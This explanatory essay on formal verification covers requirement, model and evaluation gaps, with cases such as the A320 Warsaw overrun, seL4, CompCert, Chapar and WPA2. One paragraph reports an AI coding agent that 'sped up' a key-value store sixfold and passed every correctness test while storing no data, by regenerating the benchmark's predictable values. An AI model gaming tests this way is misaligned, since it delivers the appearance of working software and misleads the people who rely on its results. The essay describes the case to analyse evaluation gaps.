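# The gap between a formal model and the real system, and the layered checks that narrow it

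## What a proof about a system says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system has a stated property, for example that an operating system never lets one program read another's memory. A proof covers all of a system's possible inputs, while testing covers only some, so engineers use proofs for software whose failure would kill people or lose a great deal of money. But proofs are about mathematical objects, and a computer is a physical one. The people who write the proof therefore first describe the system and its surroundings in mathematical terms, then prove a theorem about that description, which is called the formal model. How useful the theorem is to someone who uses the real system depends on how well the model fits that system.

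### A small program and its proof

Take a machine that sells tickets for a hall with 100 seats. Its program keeps one number, `sold`:

```
sold := 0
repeat forever:
    wait for a button press
    if sold < 100:
        sold := sold + 1
        print a ticket
```

The implementation is this code plus any configuration installed with it on the machine. The specification is the property that the machine should have, stated precisely enough to reason about. In this case, it is that the number of printed tickets never exceeds 100. The formal model has two numbers, `sold` and `printed`, which both start at zero. A button press adds one to each if `sold` is below 100 and otherwise changes nothing.

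The claim to prove is that `printed` always equals `sold` and that `sold` never exceeds 100. Both parts hold at the start. Suppose they hold before some press. If `sold` is below 100, the press raises both numbers by one, so they stay equal and `sold` is at most 100. If `sold` is already 100, nothing changes. The claim therefore holds after any number of presses, and the specification follows from it. Testing can't establish this because it can cover only a finite number of presses.

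For a large program, the same kind of argument can run to many thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in arguments that long. So they write the proof in a formal language and run it through a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The part of the checker that applies those rules is called its kernel.

The model also contains environment assumptions, which the proof takes as given: the power never fails, so `sold` keeps its value between presses; presses arrive one at a time; and each print command produces exactly one ticket. If one of these is false, the machine can oversell even though the proof is correct. For example, if the power fails after 60 sales and the program restarts with `sold` at zero, the machine can print another 100 tickets, making 160 tickets for 100 seats.

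The trusted computing base is the set of parts that no proof covers but that must work correctly for the theorem to apply to the running machine. For the ticket machine, it includes the compiler (which turns the code into processor instructions), the processor, the printer and the kernel of the proof checker. Some environment assumptions are about these parts, such as "the processor adds one correctly".

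### Three gaps

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, offer a compact notation for all this. They wrote it with AI coding agents in mind, but it fits any software. P is the implementation. R is the written requirements, which is where a specification belongs. M is the environment model and W the real world in which P runs. I is the intent of the stakeholders, the people entitled to judge whether the system behaves acceptably. An evaluator E, which may be a code review, a test suite or a machine-checked proof, accepts or rejects P. A successful proof has this form:

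> P satisfies R under M.

What people want to know is something else:

> P satisfies I in W.

The requirement gap is the difference between R and I. A ticket machine that never prints anything meets the specification above, since zero is less than 100, but it isn't what the owner of the hall wants. Requirements can also be ambiguous, conflict with one another or go out of date. Nobody can check R against a definitive copy of I, because intent, as Krentsel and colleagues define it, has no authoritative written form, and any attempt to write it down becomes part of R.

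The model gap is the difference between M and W. The power cut is one example. Another arises when a proof that a storage system survives crashes assumes that a "flush" command forces data onto the disk, but the disk in use doesn't do that. M has to leave things out, since nobody could reason about a model that contained everything. An omission becomes a problem when the missing thing determines whether P does what people want.

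The evaluation gap is a failure of checking in which E accepts P even though P violates R in some execution that M allows. For example, if the programmer had typed `sold <= 100`, the machine would print 101 tickets, but a tester who pressed the button only fifty times would not notice the error.

One of the cases in the paper shows the requirement gap and the model gap together. An AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns a stored value for each key. The agent's version raised throughput about sixfold and passed every correctness test without storing any data. The benchmark generated its values in a predictable way, so the program regenerated them on demand. No written rule required the store to keep whatever a client gives it, and the researchers admit that they had not thought to state one. This is a requirement gap. The benchmark's values were also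 predictable, unlike those of real clients, which is a model gap. Closing either gap, by adding the requirement or by making the benchmark more realistic, would leave the other open.

A proof can close the evaluation gap because it covers every execution that M admits, leaving none in which P could violate R unnoticed. This holds for fixed R and M, and only if the logic is sound and the trusted computing base works. Krentsel and colleagues cite the operating-system kernel seL4 and the distributed-systems project IronFleet as real systems with guarantees of this kind, though researchers have still found bugs in verified systems. A proof cannot close the other two gaps because it takes R and M as given and never refers to I or W. Someone who notices that power cuts happen can add them to M, but the old proof would not have revealed that they were missing.

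Krentsel and colleagues go further and argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that these two gaps are closed. They allow exceptions for tightly bounded cases. If the only requirement for an 8-bit adder is that it return (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, under fixed Boolean rules, then R can state exactly that and M can contain every pair, so both gaps close for that property alone. Anyone who also cares about the adder's timing or power consumption has to extend R and M, which may open new gaps.

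### Domain knowledge and the machine

The separation of program, wish and world is much older than coding agents. The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked it out in the 1990s; in her own account, Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, traces it from a joint paper of 1992 to the mature version of 1997. Their central formula is

> K, S ⊢ R

In the formula above, K is domain knowledge, S is the specification and R is the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from K and S by logic alone. Michael Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) uses E instead of K and defines each term strictly. A requirement is a condition in the machine's surroundings that the customer wants the machine to bring about. Domain knowledge is what holds in those surroundings whatever the machine does. "Specification" has a narrower meaning than in everyday usage, because a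 specification mentions only events and states at the boundary, which the machine and its surroundings share. K corresponds roughly to M in the newer notation, and a programmer who proves that P satisfies S has thereby shown that P satisfies R, assuming K.

His main example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the requested floor, but the computer can only switch the motor and read a sensor, with no direct access to the car's position. K adds that the sensor at a floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and that a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. S can then be "when the sensor at the requested floor comes on, switch the motor off", and the rising car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

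Michael Jackson insists that the formula is an entailment, not an implication. Suppose the engineers forget to write down the 8 inches. The implication "if K and S hold, then R holds" may still be true of this particular lift, but that is one more fact about the lift that nobody has written down or checked. For the entailment to hold, K and S must suffice without any further knowledge of the surroundings, so the engineers must state in K every fact the design depends on. People can then examine those facts, which may still be false.

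### The aircraft on the wet runway

A well-known example shows what happens when one of them is false. Daniel Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, tells it, and credits the view of requirements behind it to Michael Jackson. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after touchdown, and would be dangerous in flight, so the software should allow it only on the ground. Sensors send pulses when the wheels turn, and the software uses the pulses as its sign that the aircraft has landed. In lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) split the reasoning into four statements, where D1 and D2 together make up K:

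| | Statement | Dry runway | Wet runway, wheels not turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | The software allows reverse thrust if and only if it receives wheel pulses | true | true |
| D1 | Wheel pulses arrive if and only if the wheels are turning | true | true |
| D2 | The wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway | true | **false** |
| R | Reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway | true | **false** |

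The software allows reverse thrust exactly when pulses arrive, pulses arrive exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, so R follows. A proof checker would accept this deduction. On a wet runway, however, the aircraft can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without its wheels turning. No pulses arrive, so the software withholds reverse thrust, as S requires, even though the aircraft is moving fast along the ground. Because the deduction is still valid, and R is false while S is true, something in K must be false, and here it is D2.

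Whether this is a model gap or a requirement gap depends on how the engineers worded R. In the table, R is about the aircraft, so the fault is a false statement about the world, which is a model gap. In Daniel Jackson's account, the designers' requirement was itself about wheel pulses. Software that meets that requirement still meets it on a wet runway, and the fault is that the requirement differs from what people wanted. Jackson argues for stating critical properties in terms of the final physical effect, even though that is further from the code. In radiotherapy, this means the dose that reaches the patient rather than the beam settings that the program computes. If the designers had written "on the ground" instead of "wheel pulses", somebody would have had to write down the assumption that the two were equivalent, and somebody else might have questioned it.

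The example is based on a real accident. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and crossed an earth bank before stopping. The accident killed two people and injured others (Ladkin, 1995). Ladkin's paper, *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, rewrites the flight crew manual's description of the braking system in a formal notation, which helped him find ambiguities and omissions in it. Daniel Jackson calls his own account simplified and refers readers to the incident report. The four statements are an exercise in logic and don't establish why the aircraft overran.

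The result can be wrong even when every statement in K is true. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde considers a controller that must release a car's handbrake when the engine speed rises, as a sign that the driver wants to set off. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so the controller releases the brake of a parked car when someone inside turns the air conditioner on. In this case the engineers have to change R. Van Lamsweerde also distinguishes laws of nature, which will not stop holding, from hypotheses about how the world usually is, which may. D2 was a hypothesis that could easily be mistaken for a law.

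### Refinement

Jackson and Zave's formula begins with S, so somebody still has to show that the code satisfies S. Very often the theorem is about a model of the program and not about the program text. Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, writes a safety theorem for a controlled physical system as

> A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S

where S now stands for safety. If conditions A hold at the start, then after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the plant (the physical thing under control) responds, the system is in a safe state. Both `ctrl` and `plant` are models. Platzer lists the difference between the modelled controller and the one that engineers actually build as a separate thing that can go wrong, next to the difference between the modelled plant and real physics.

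Refinement is the relation that carries a theorem from a model of the program to the program. Call one possible sequence of events a behaviour. An implementation refines a model when every behaviour of the implementation is also a behaviour of the model:

> behaviours(P) ⊆ behaviours(model)

Shrink the ticket hall to two seats, and the whole system has three states.

| Tickets sold so far | What the model allows at the next press | What the program does |
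|---|---|---|
| 0 | sell or refuse | sell |
| 1 | sell or refuse | sell |
| 2 | refuse | refuse |

Three presses give eight conceivable sequences of sales and refusals. The model allows all of them except sale, sale, sale. The program always produces sale, sale, refusal, which is one of the seven allowed sequences. Longer sequences are also allowed, because in each state the program does something that the model allows. The program therefore refines the model. Since no behaviour of the model sells three tickets, the program never sells three tickets. More generally, any property that holds for each individual behaviour of the model also holds for each behaviour of the program.

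Inclusion can also be proved in steps. If the code refines a detailed design, and the design refines an abstract model, then the code refines the abstract model. Börger's *Why Programming Must Be Supported by Modeling and How?* describes software development as a chain of such steps. The chain starts from a model that developers and experts in the application have agreed on. Each step adds some implementation detail and has its own check.

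A program that refuses every customer also refines the model, because three refusals in a row is one of the seven sequences. Refinement excludes bad behaviour but doesn't require the program to do anything useful. A model that requires ticket sales has to leave "or refuse" out of its first two rows.

Refinement also depends on which behaviours the engineers attribute to the program. In the table, the program runs on a computer that never loses its memory. If the power fails after the second sale, the restarted machine sells a third ticket, which the model forbids. If the engineers add restarts to the program's possible behaviours, the refinement proof fails until somebody changes the program so that `sold` survives a restart.

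## Can a proof vouch for its own model?

The proof for the ticket machine did not cover power cuts until somebody thought of them and added restarts to the program's possible behaviours. In the 1980s a computer scientist and a philosopher argued, on different grounds, that no proof can show that nothing important is missing from its model. The computer scientist's argument has held up better.

### Smith's argument

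On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. In fact the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time, and no counter-attack followed. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asks whether a proof that the warning system was correct would have prevented the alarm. He answers no, and his argument goes roughly like this:

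1. A computer acts on a model of its surroundings, and every model has to leave things out.
2. The computer's actions take place in the real surroundings, including the parts that the model leaves out.
3. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program satisfies the specification. The program and the specification are both descriptions in the terms of the model.
4. The proof therefore doesn't touch the relation between the model and the surroundings, and can't show that the model is good enough.

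Smith thinks "correctness" is a misleading word for what such a proof shows and proposes "relative consistency" instead. His example is a program that must split a number C into factors A and B, where the specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and a valid proof shows that it meets the specification. If the programmer then forbids 1 as a factor, a program that returns −1 and −14 still passes. A valid proof would have exposed neither the requirement gap in the factoring program nor the model gap in the Thule system.

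Most omissions do no harm. A model for setting drug doses can safely ignore the patient's taste in music. Smith accepts this, and says that the Thule model failed because it differed from the world in a way that mattered. But a proof provides no way to tell harmless omissions from dangerous ones. Smith also treats mathematics as a special case because its subject matter is abstract structures, and Ladkin keeps that possible exception when he restates the argument.

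Adding the moon to the model and proving the theorem again fixes that one omission, once somebody has thought of it. Smith uses a refrigerator to explain why the list of things to think of has no natural end. A buyer writes a contract that specifies an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a maximum power consumption, a price and a volume. The buyer also wants a refrigerator that doesn't fling projectiles when the door opens, but wouldn't think to write that down. The buyer could also put a running toaster inside, or turn the refrigerator upside down, and complain that it misses the temperature range. Contracts between people work because both sides read them with common sense, which a formal specification can't rely on.

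Smith supports his last step by remarking that nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. The branch of logic called model theory covers only how descriptions relate to models. His remark was about the state of knowledge in 1985, and the argument doesn't depend on it. Even with a theory of how models relate to the world, an engineer who wanted to derive anything about Thule would have to supply a description of the sky over Greenland, and that description could still leave out something important.

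Logic can still find some faults in a model. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) gives the example of a specification that requires one variable to equal both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every proof succeeds, and most tools for the B method, a widely used formal method, report the specification as "100% proven". Trying to write a program that meets the specification exposes the contradiction, because no such program exists. The paper also describes a published database model in which every new person must have a father and a mother. The database starts empty, so nobody can ever be added. Checks for such faults are worth running, but a model can pass all of them and still omit something in the real world that affects the system.

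### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare called programming an exact science because, in principle, one can deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. James Fetzer responded to claims like this in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that the word "program" covers two things. An algorithm is an abstract structure that people can prove theorems about, while a program loaded into a machine causes physical events. Fetzer argued that deduction gives certainty only about abstract things, because knowledge of physical things rests on experience and may turn out wrong. He concluded that a general and completely reliable way of guaranteeing what programs do when they run is "not even a theoretical possibility".

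The article drew furious letters to the *Communications of the ACM*, which had published it. In 1989 the logician Jon Barwise went through the more thoughtful ones in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. One letter, from Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith), summarised Fetzer in three points: verifiers aim to guarantee how programs perform; they can do this for algorithms but not for programs that machines execute; and the attempt gains little and may lose a lot. Fetzer accepted the summary, provided that the first point described the verifiers' position and not his own.

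Nobody in Barwise's account argues that a proof makes a physical machine's behaviour certain. Bevier, Smith and Young gave up on certainty and described verification as a physical science that makes highly accurate predictions. They also held that Fetzer's gap becomes very small once the description of the machine goes down to its logic gates. A physical AND gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical function of the same name, but denying any relation between the two would mean denying that mathematics can usefully describe anything physical.

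This seems right, and it shows where Fetzer's argument goes wrong. His premises support the conclusion that certainty is unavailable, but not that there is little to gain. Astronomers have no certainty about satellites either. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, observed in a letter to Barwise that one can predict an orbit very accurately without claiming to *prove* that the satellite will be in some small region on a given day.

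Two other respondents, Dobson and Randell, blamed both sides. They accused the verifiers of overselling their work, and Fetzer of confusing why a program works with why people believe it works. In their view, a proof is a reason to believe that a program works. It rules out certain kinds of error, but the hypothesis that the program will run correctly can still be refuted.

Barwise argued that many people in the dispute had mistaken a mathematical model for the thing it models, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. Hoare's sentence shows how easily this happens. Dudley pointed out that Barwise had quoted it without the words "in any given environment". Barwise apologised but replied that the words don't settle anything, since "environment" can mean the physical setting of the computer or a mathematical object that stands for it. Fetzer's objection applies if it means the physical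 setting, while Hoare's claim can be true if it means the mathematical object, and is then useful to the extent that the object fits the setting.

Barwise then treats program verification as ordinary applied mathematics, whose conclusions take the form "if the model fits, the machine will do this". There is usually no proof that the model fits, but there can be good evidence. He thinks the evidence about computers is better than average, because people build computers and know how they work. He is much more pessimistic about modelling the users and the surroundings. He writes that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user, which might have to include her beliefs about the program, her wishes and her skill with a mouse.

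### Moving the boundary down

The remark about logic gates also suggests a practical reply. If a proof takes something for granted about the layer below, engineers can try to prove that too, and so move the verification boundary down. Each move replaces one set of assumptions with another:

| Lowest level the proof reaches | What it still takes as given |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | The programmer has coded the algorithm correctly, and everything below works |
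| Source code | The compiler translates the code correctly, and the processor works |
| Machine code | Each processor instruction does what the model of the processor says |
| Logic gates | The physical gates behave like their mathematical counterparts |

For a long time, few proofs about realistic programs came close to the lower rows of the table. Myreen (2008) wrote in *Formal verification of machine-code programs* that few approaches yet dealt with realistically modelled machine code. The proofs for the operating-system kernel seL4 later got most of the way down the table. An operating-system kernel is the part that has full control of the processor and keeps other programs apart (it is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker).

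The developers of seL4, Klein and colleagues, published its main proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). It is a refinement proof, showing that about 8,700 lines of C code correctly implement an abstract specification. It implies that the kernel never crashes, as long as the assumptions hold. The proof covers a much larger program than the several hundred lines that Smith gave as the limit in 1985, but Smith had expressly set size aside and based his argument on models.

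The developers say that in 2009 they assumed the compiler, about 600 lines of handwritten assembly code, and the hardware were correct, including the handling of the hardware's caches (small, fast memories that hold copies of data). They also left out the boot code, so the theorem assumes that the kernel is already in memory and in a correct initial state. If the boot code sets up a different state, the theorem doesn't apply.

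In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the need to trust the compiler for the C code that the proof covers. They translated the compiled machine code into logic and used automatic provers to show that it matches the C code. This step needs a mathematical model of what each Arm instruction does. Engineers can test such a model against real chips, but they can't derive it from the kernel's code. The proof still assumed that the handwritten assembly and the boot code were correct.

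Timing is a different sort of omission. Also in 2013, Murray and colleagues proved that a suitably configured seL4 stops information from leaking between programs that should be separate. The theorem covers leaks through the parts of the machine that its model describes, such as memory. The model leaves out timing channels, through which a program can sometimes learn another program's secrets from how long its own operations take. The developers acknowledged this. The proof is still valid, but a customer who hears "no leaks" without the qualification will expect more than the theorem provides.

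The engineers' reply is strong, because a claim about one processor's instructions is much easier to examine than a claim that a whole computer works. But however far down the boundary moves, the last assumption is about something physical. Moving the boundary also does nothing about the computer's surroundings. The moon was outside the Thule computer, so even a proof down to the last gate would have shown only that the computer followed its program when it turned the moon's reflection into a missile warning.

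### Open worlds and closed ones

Krentsel and colleagues turn these older arguments into a claim about certification. To certify the model gap closed, someone would have to show that the model contains every condition in the world that could affect whether the software does what people want. They consider the ways in which one might try this:

- *Enlarge the model.* The question then becomes whether the enlarged model is complete.
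- *Write a formal specification of the world itself and prove the software correct against that.* Such a specification is another model, and the same question applies to it.
- *Skip the model and test in the real world.* Many relevant conditions are too numerous, slow, expensive or dangerous to try out, such as a large power failure or a real break-in, and others don't exist yet at the time of the test.

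Meanwhile, hardware and workloads change, attackers adapt, and the software itself may change how its users behave.

One approach to the requirement gap is to record the stakeholders' verdict on every possible behaviour. But people often can't state what they want until they see it go wrong, and they change their minds as they learn. For example, somebody may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid out a four-figure one. Listing every behaviour in every relevant condition would also require a complete model of the world. The other approach is to replace the people with a formula or a trained predictor of their verdicts. A formula would have to capture their unspoken knowledge and future changes of mind, and a predictor can match every past verdict and still get the next case wrong.

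This is an argument by elimination, not an impossibility theorem, and the word "generally" in the claim allows for exceptions. The part about models is still hard to escape, because each formal remedy produces another model. The part about requirements depends more on facts about people and is weaker where people want something simple. The argument is also about what anyone can *certify*, so a gap may be closed even if nobody can show that it is.

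Krentsel and colleagues allow the 8-bit adder as an exception. Its "world", pairs of numbers under fixed Boolean rules, is already a formal object, so a proof can cover all of it. The adder has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, few enough for a computer to check them all, but its small size doesn't explain the exception, since the two-seat ticket machine had three states and a power cut still defeated it. If a physical adder chip gives the right answer for all 65,536 pairs, the test shows only how that chip behaved at the temperature and voltage used.

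Checking a mathematical proof inside a fixed formal system leaves almost no model gap, because the proof is only about what follows from that system's rules, although someone may have formalized the original conjecture incorrectly. Digital hardware design comes fairly close, since the design languages define inputs and states precisely, but they don't cover manufacturing variation, heat or information leaks through power consumption unless engineers add models of those as well. Closed systems are therefore a real but narrow exception to the argument, and anyone who claims it for a physical device has to give evidence that the device is as closed as its description.

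### Strong and weak evidence of fit

Some models are still better than others. Paulson (2025) notes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that proofs about a security architecture typically assume that nobody can break the underlying encryption, and that programmers normally assume that the compiler works. Paulson says someone must address each such assumption somehow, though not necessarily with a proof. Most people who verify systems probably work with the same attitude.

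Smith illustrates what evidence for a model should look like with an industrial robot that builds an internal picture of a wheel on a conveyor belt and reaches for it. Its force sensors register whether the claw has closed on the wheel, so every attempt tests the model against the real wheel. For this to work, the system needs adequate sensors and a way to revise the model, and mistakes must be small enough to recover from, as a dropped wheel is. The model of a processor's instructions can be checked in a similar way, because tests can compare its predictions with a real chip's behavior easily and as often as anyone likes.

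Missile defence is at the other extreme. Smith was writing about the American "Star Wars" programme, which planners expected to need at least ten million lines of code. Nobody could try it out under real conditions without a nuclear war. The usual substitute is simulation, but Smith objects that a simulation is also built from a model, so it tests the program against that model without testing whether the model fits the world. His objection is too sweeping if the simulation replays recordings from the real world. A few months of recorded radar signals from Thule would have included the moon, whether or not any engineer had thought of it. But no such recording exists for a massive missile attack, so Smith's objection stands for that part of the model.

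## Where formally verified systems have failed

Smith and Fetzer had few verified programs of any size to look at, so they argued from what a proof is. Since then researchers have proved theorems about compilers, distributed databases and cryptographic libraries, and other researchers have gone looking for bugs in the results. They found plenty, but hardly any in code that a completed proof covers. It helps to sort the bugs by where the mistake lies:

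| Place | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Specification | The code satisfies the stated property, but the property is wrong or too weak |
| Omitted behaviour | The system or its surroundings do something that the model doesn't describe |
| Unverified code at the boundary | Code that passes data into or out of the verified part makes a mistake |
| Tools and runtime | The software that checks the proof, translates the program or runs it is faulty |

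A wrong specification is a requirement gap, and an omitted behaviour is a model gap. Unverified code, tools and runtime belong to the trusted computing base. Most of the known bugs are just outside the verification boundary, which separates code covered by machine-checked proofs from code that people trust without them.

### Unverified code at the boundary

A distributed system spreads one service over several computers, which have to agree on the data even when messages are lost and machines crash. The protocols for reaching agreement are very hard to program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months examining three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications for hidden assumptions and wrote their own test cases. They also used fuzzing,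 which is automated testing with unexpected inputs, to duplicate and reorder network packets, interrupt disk writes and produce spurious operating-system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifiers.

They found 16 bugs:

| System | Lines of code | Specification | Tools | Shim layer | Verified protocol |
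|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The shim, the specification and the auxiliary tools together usually come to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base. Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang, even though these systems are meant to keep running when something fails.

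Most of the mistakes are ordinary. Verdi's server relied on a single operating system call to deliver a client's complete request, and it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. It also used line breaks to separate commands without checking for line breaks inside them, so a client could hide a second command inside a key's name. Responses then no longer matched requests, and a request for the first key returned the value of the second. When Verdi saved a fresh copy of its data, it erased the old copy before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between those two steps lost data.

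Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. They also found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components. That fits the idea that verifying more of a system helps, although IronFleet is only one example.

Researchers had seen much the same pattern six years earlier in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces (the text form of processor instructions) behaves as the C program should. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and another 52 unspecified. Csmith is designed to write programs that don't depend on any of these, so each program has one correct result. The researchers compiled each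 program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums they printed. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

This was the first case of silently wrong code that they found in CompCert:

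```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

CompCert 1.6 for the PowerPC processor miscompiled a function that returns the result of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so the function should return 1, but the compiled code returned 0. CompCert had used an unsigned comparison instead of a signed one, and an unsigned comparison reads the bits of −1 as 4,294,967,295. The mistake was in the front end, which reads the source text and works out the types, and which was then unverified. The proof covered only the later stages, so it guaranteed a correct translation of the wrong comparison. Yang and colleagues found this bug and five others like it in the front end, and CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover the type conversions involved.

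By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs. Csmith is designed mainly to test the middle of a compiler, where the optimisations happen. All the other compilers had bugs in that part, which is formally verified in CompCert.

A later review, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), examined everything that CompCert's proof takes on trust, in the official releases and two variants. It reports no problems in the verified parts. Most of the bugs were in the last stage, where unverified code takes the list of instructions produced by the verified part, expands some of them into several processor instructions, and prints the result as text. In one variant, this code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which inverts every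 bit of the result. In CompCert itself, the code for copying a block of memory checked incorrectly whether two registers were the same, and on four processor families the compiler silently produced a faulty program.

Monniaux and Boulmé blame the bugs in CompCert's printing routines on tedium and a lack of systematic tests. They also observe that academics put a lot of effort into removing two other parts of the trusted computing base, which are more interesting to a logician: the axioms that link CompCert to outside code, and the tool that turns its Coq source into an executable program. They found no bugs arising from either.

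### Behaviour that the model leaves out

Chapar, one of the three distributed systems, stores values under keys and copies each change to all its servers. Its proof establishes causal consistency, which means roughly that nobody can see an effect without its cause. Fonseca and colleagues broke this with one duplicated packet:

1. Client A sets `key` to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and sets `key-effect` to "Reply".
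3. The network delivers A's first change to another server a second time. The server applies it again, and `key` goes back to "NA".
4. Client C, on that server, reads "Reply" and then "NA". C sees the answer but not the question.

Before applying a change, a Chapar server checks that it already has every earlier change the new one depends on. This check is enough if the network delivers each message exactly once, but Chapar sent its messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can drop, duplicate or reorder them. If a packet was lost, the server that missed it would never show that change and might not apply later changes that depended on it.

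The developers replied that causal consistency holds if the communication properties in their model hold. This is correct, so the theorem still holds. The developers suggested several repairs, including giving up UDP, adding acknowledgements, and adding reordering to the model. Fonseca and colleagues classify these two bugs as shim-layer bugs, but they could equally be classified as omitted behaviour, depending on whether one would rather fix the code or the model.

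Models also commonly omit memory limits. A Verdi server crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that listed the missing requests called itself once per request and ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. The tools had generated this function from verified code and its logic was correct, but the model put no limit on memory. "No bugs in the verified protocols" therefore means only that their logic had no mistakes.

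CompCert's model has similar gaps. It assumes that requests for memory always succeed, so in theory an optimisation proved correct could delete a programmer's check for failure, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does. Its model of the PowerPC processor also left out the size limit on a number inside an instruction. Yang and colleagues got CompCert to write −44,432 into a 16-bit field, whose minimum is −32,768. The assembler, which runs next, rejected that code.

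The best-known example of a step omitted from a formal model is in Wi-Fi. Under the WPA2 security standard, a device and an access point begin a connection by exchanging four messages to establish a fresh shared key. In 2005, researchers proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and that each side verifies the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on the exchange that violated neither property.

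A device installs the key when it receives the third message, and starts numbering its packets from the beginning. The key and the packet number together determine a string of random-looking bits *k*, which the device combines with the packet to encrypt it. If the access point gets no reply to the third message, it sends the message again. Many devices then installed the same key a second time and went back to the first packet number. An attacker could force this by blocking the reply. Two different packets p₁ and p₂ then went out under the same *k*:

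> c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. An attacker who can guess p₁, perhaps because it is a standard greeting, can calculate p₂ without learning the key. The proof's model covered the four messages but not when, or how often, a device installs the key. The theorem about the key's secrecy is still true, but it does not guarantee the secrecy of the traffic, which users also wanted.

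### Wrong specifications

A client of a distributed system that gets no answer will send its request again, and the server should carry it out only once. Otherwise a client that adds 1 to a counter may find that it has added 2. IronFleet's server did remove duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer removed duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about this and didn't consider it a bug, because they understood linearizability, the property in question, differently. They added a comment to the source code. Whichever interpretation is right, a programmer who builds on IronFleet could easily assume that the theorem guarantees duplicate removal when it doesn't.

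Chapar's specification bug is simpler. A test program was supposed to check that anyone who could see the post announcing a photo could also see the photo. It mistakenly checked the post again, inside a branch that ran only if the post was there, so the check could never fail.

CompCert had specification errors that did no harm but could have. Some of its instructions overwrite certain registers as a side effect, and the specification has to list these registers so that the compiler doesn't keep needed values in them. Monniaux and Boulmé found that the lists were incomplete for three processor families. CompCert happened not to keep lasting values in the unlisted registers, but somebody could have added a common optimisation that did, proved it correct, and shipped a compiler that produced wrong code.

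### A dispute over verified cryptography

In 2026 an argument broke out over how much such findings matter. Cryspen develops and maintains verified cryptographic software, including the libcrux library. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nadim Kobeissi, who works for Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, counts nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. Later versions of his paper call Cryspen "CE Labs".

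The nine bugs include a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and a missing check that the standard requires on incoming public keys. Another was a 32-bit message counter that returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library then begins to reuse numbers that it must use only once per key, the same kind of repetition that broke WPA2.

Kobeissi sorts the thirteen into five types of failure at the verification boundary and finds the same types in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. In his view, the two projects differ mainly in management: how systematically they document what they have proved, whether they run the proofs in continuous integration (automatic checks on each change to the code), and how clearly they tell users what the proofs don't cover.

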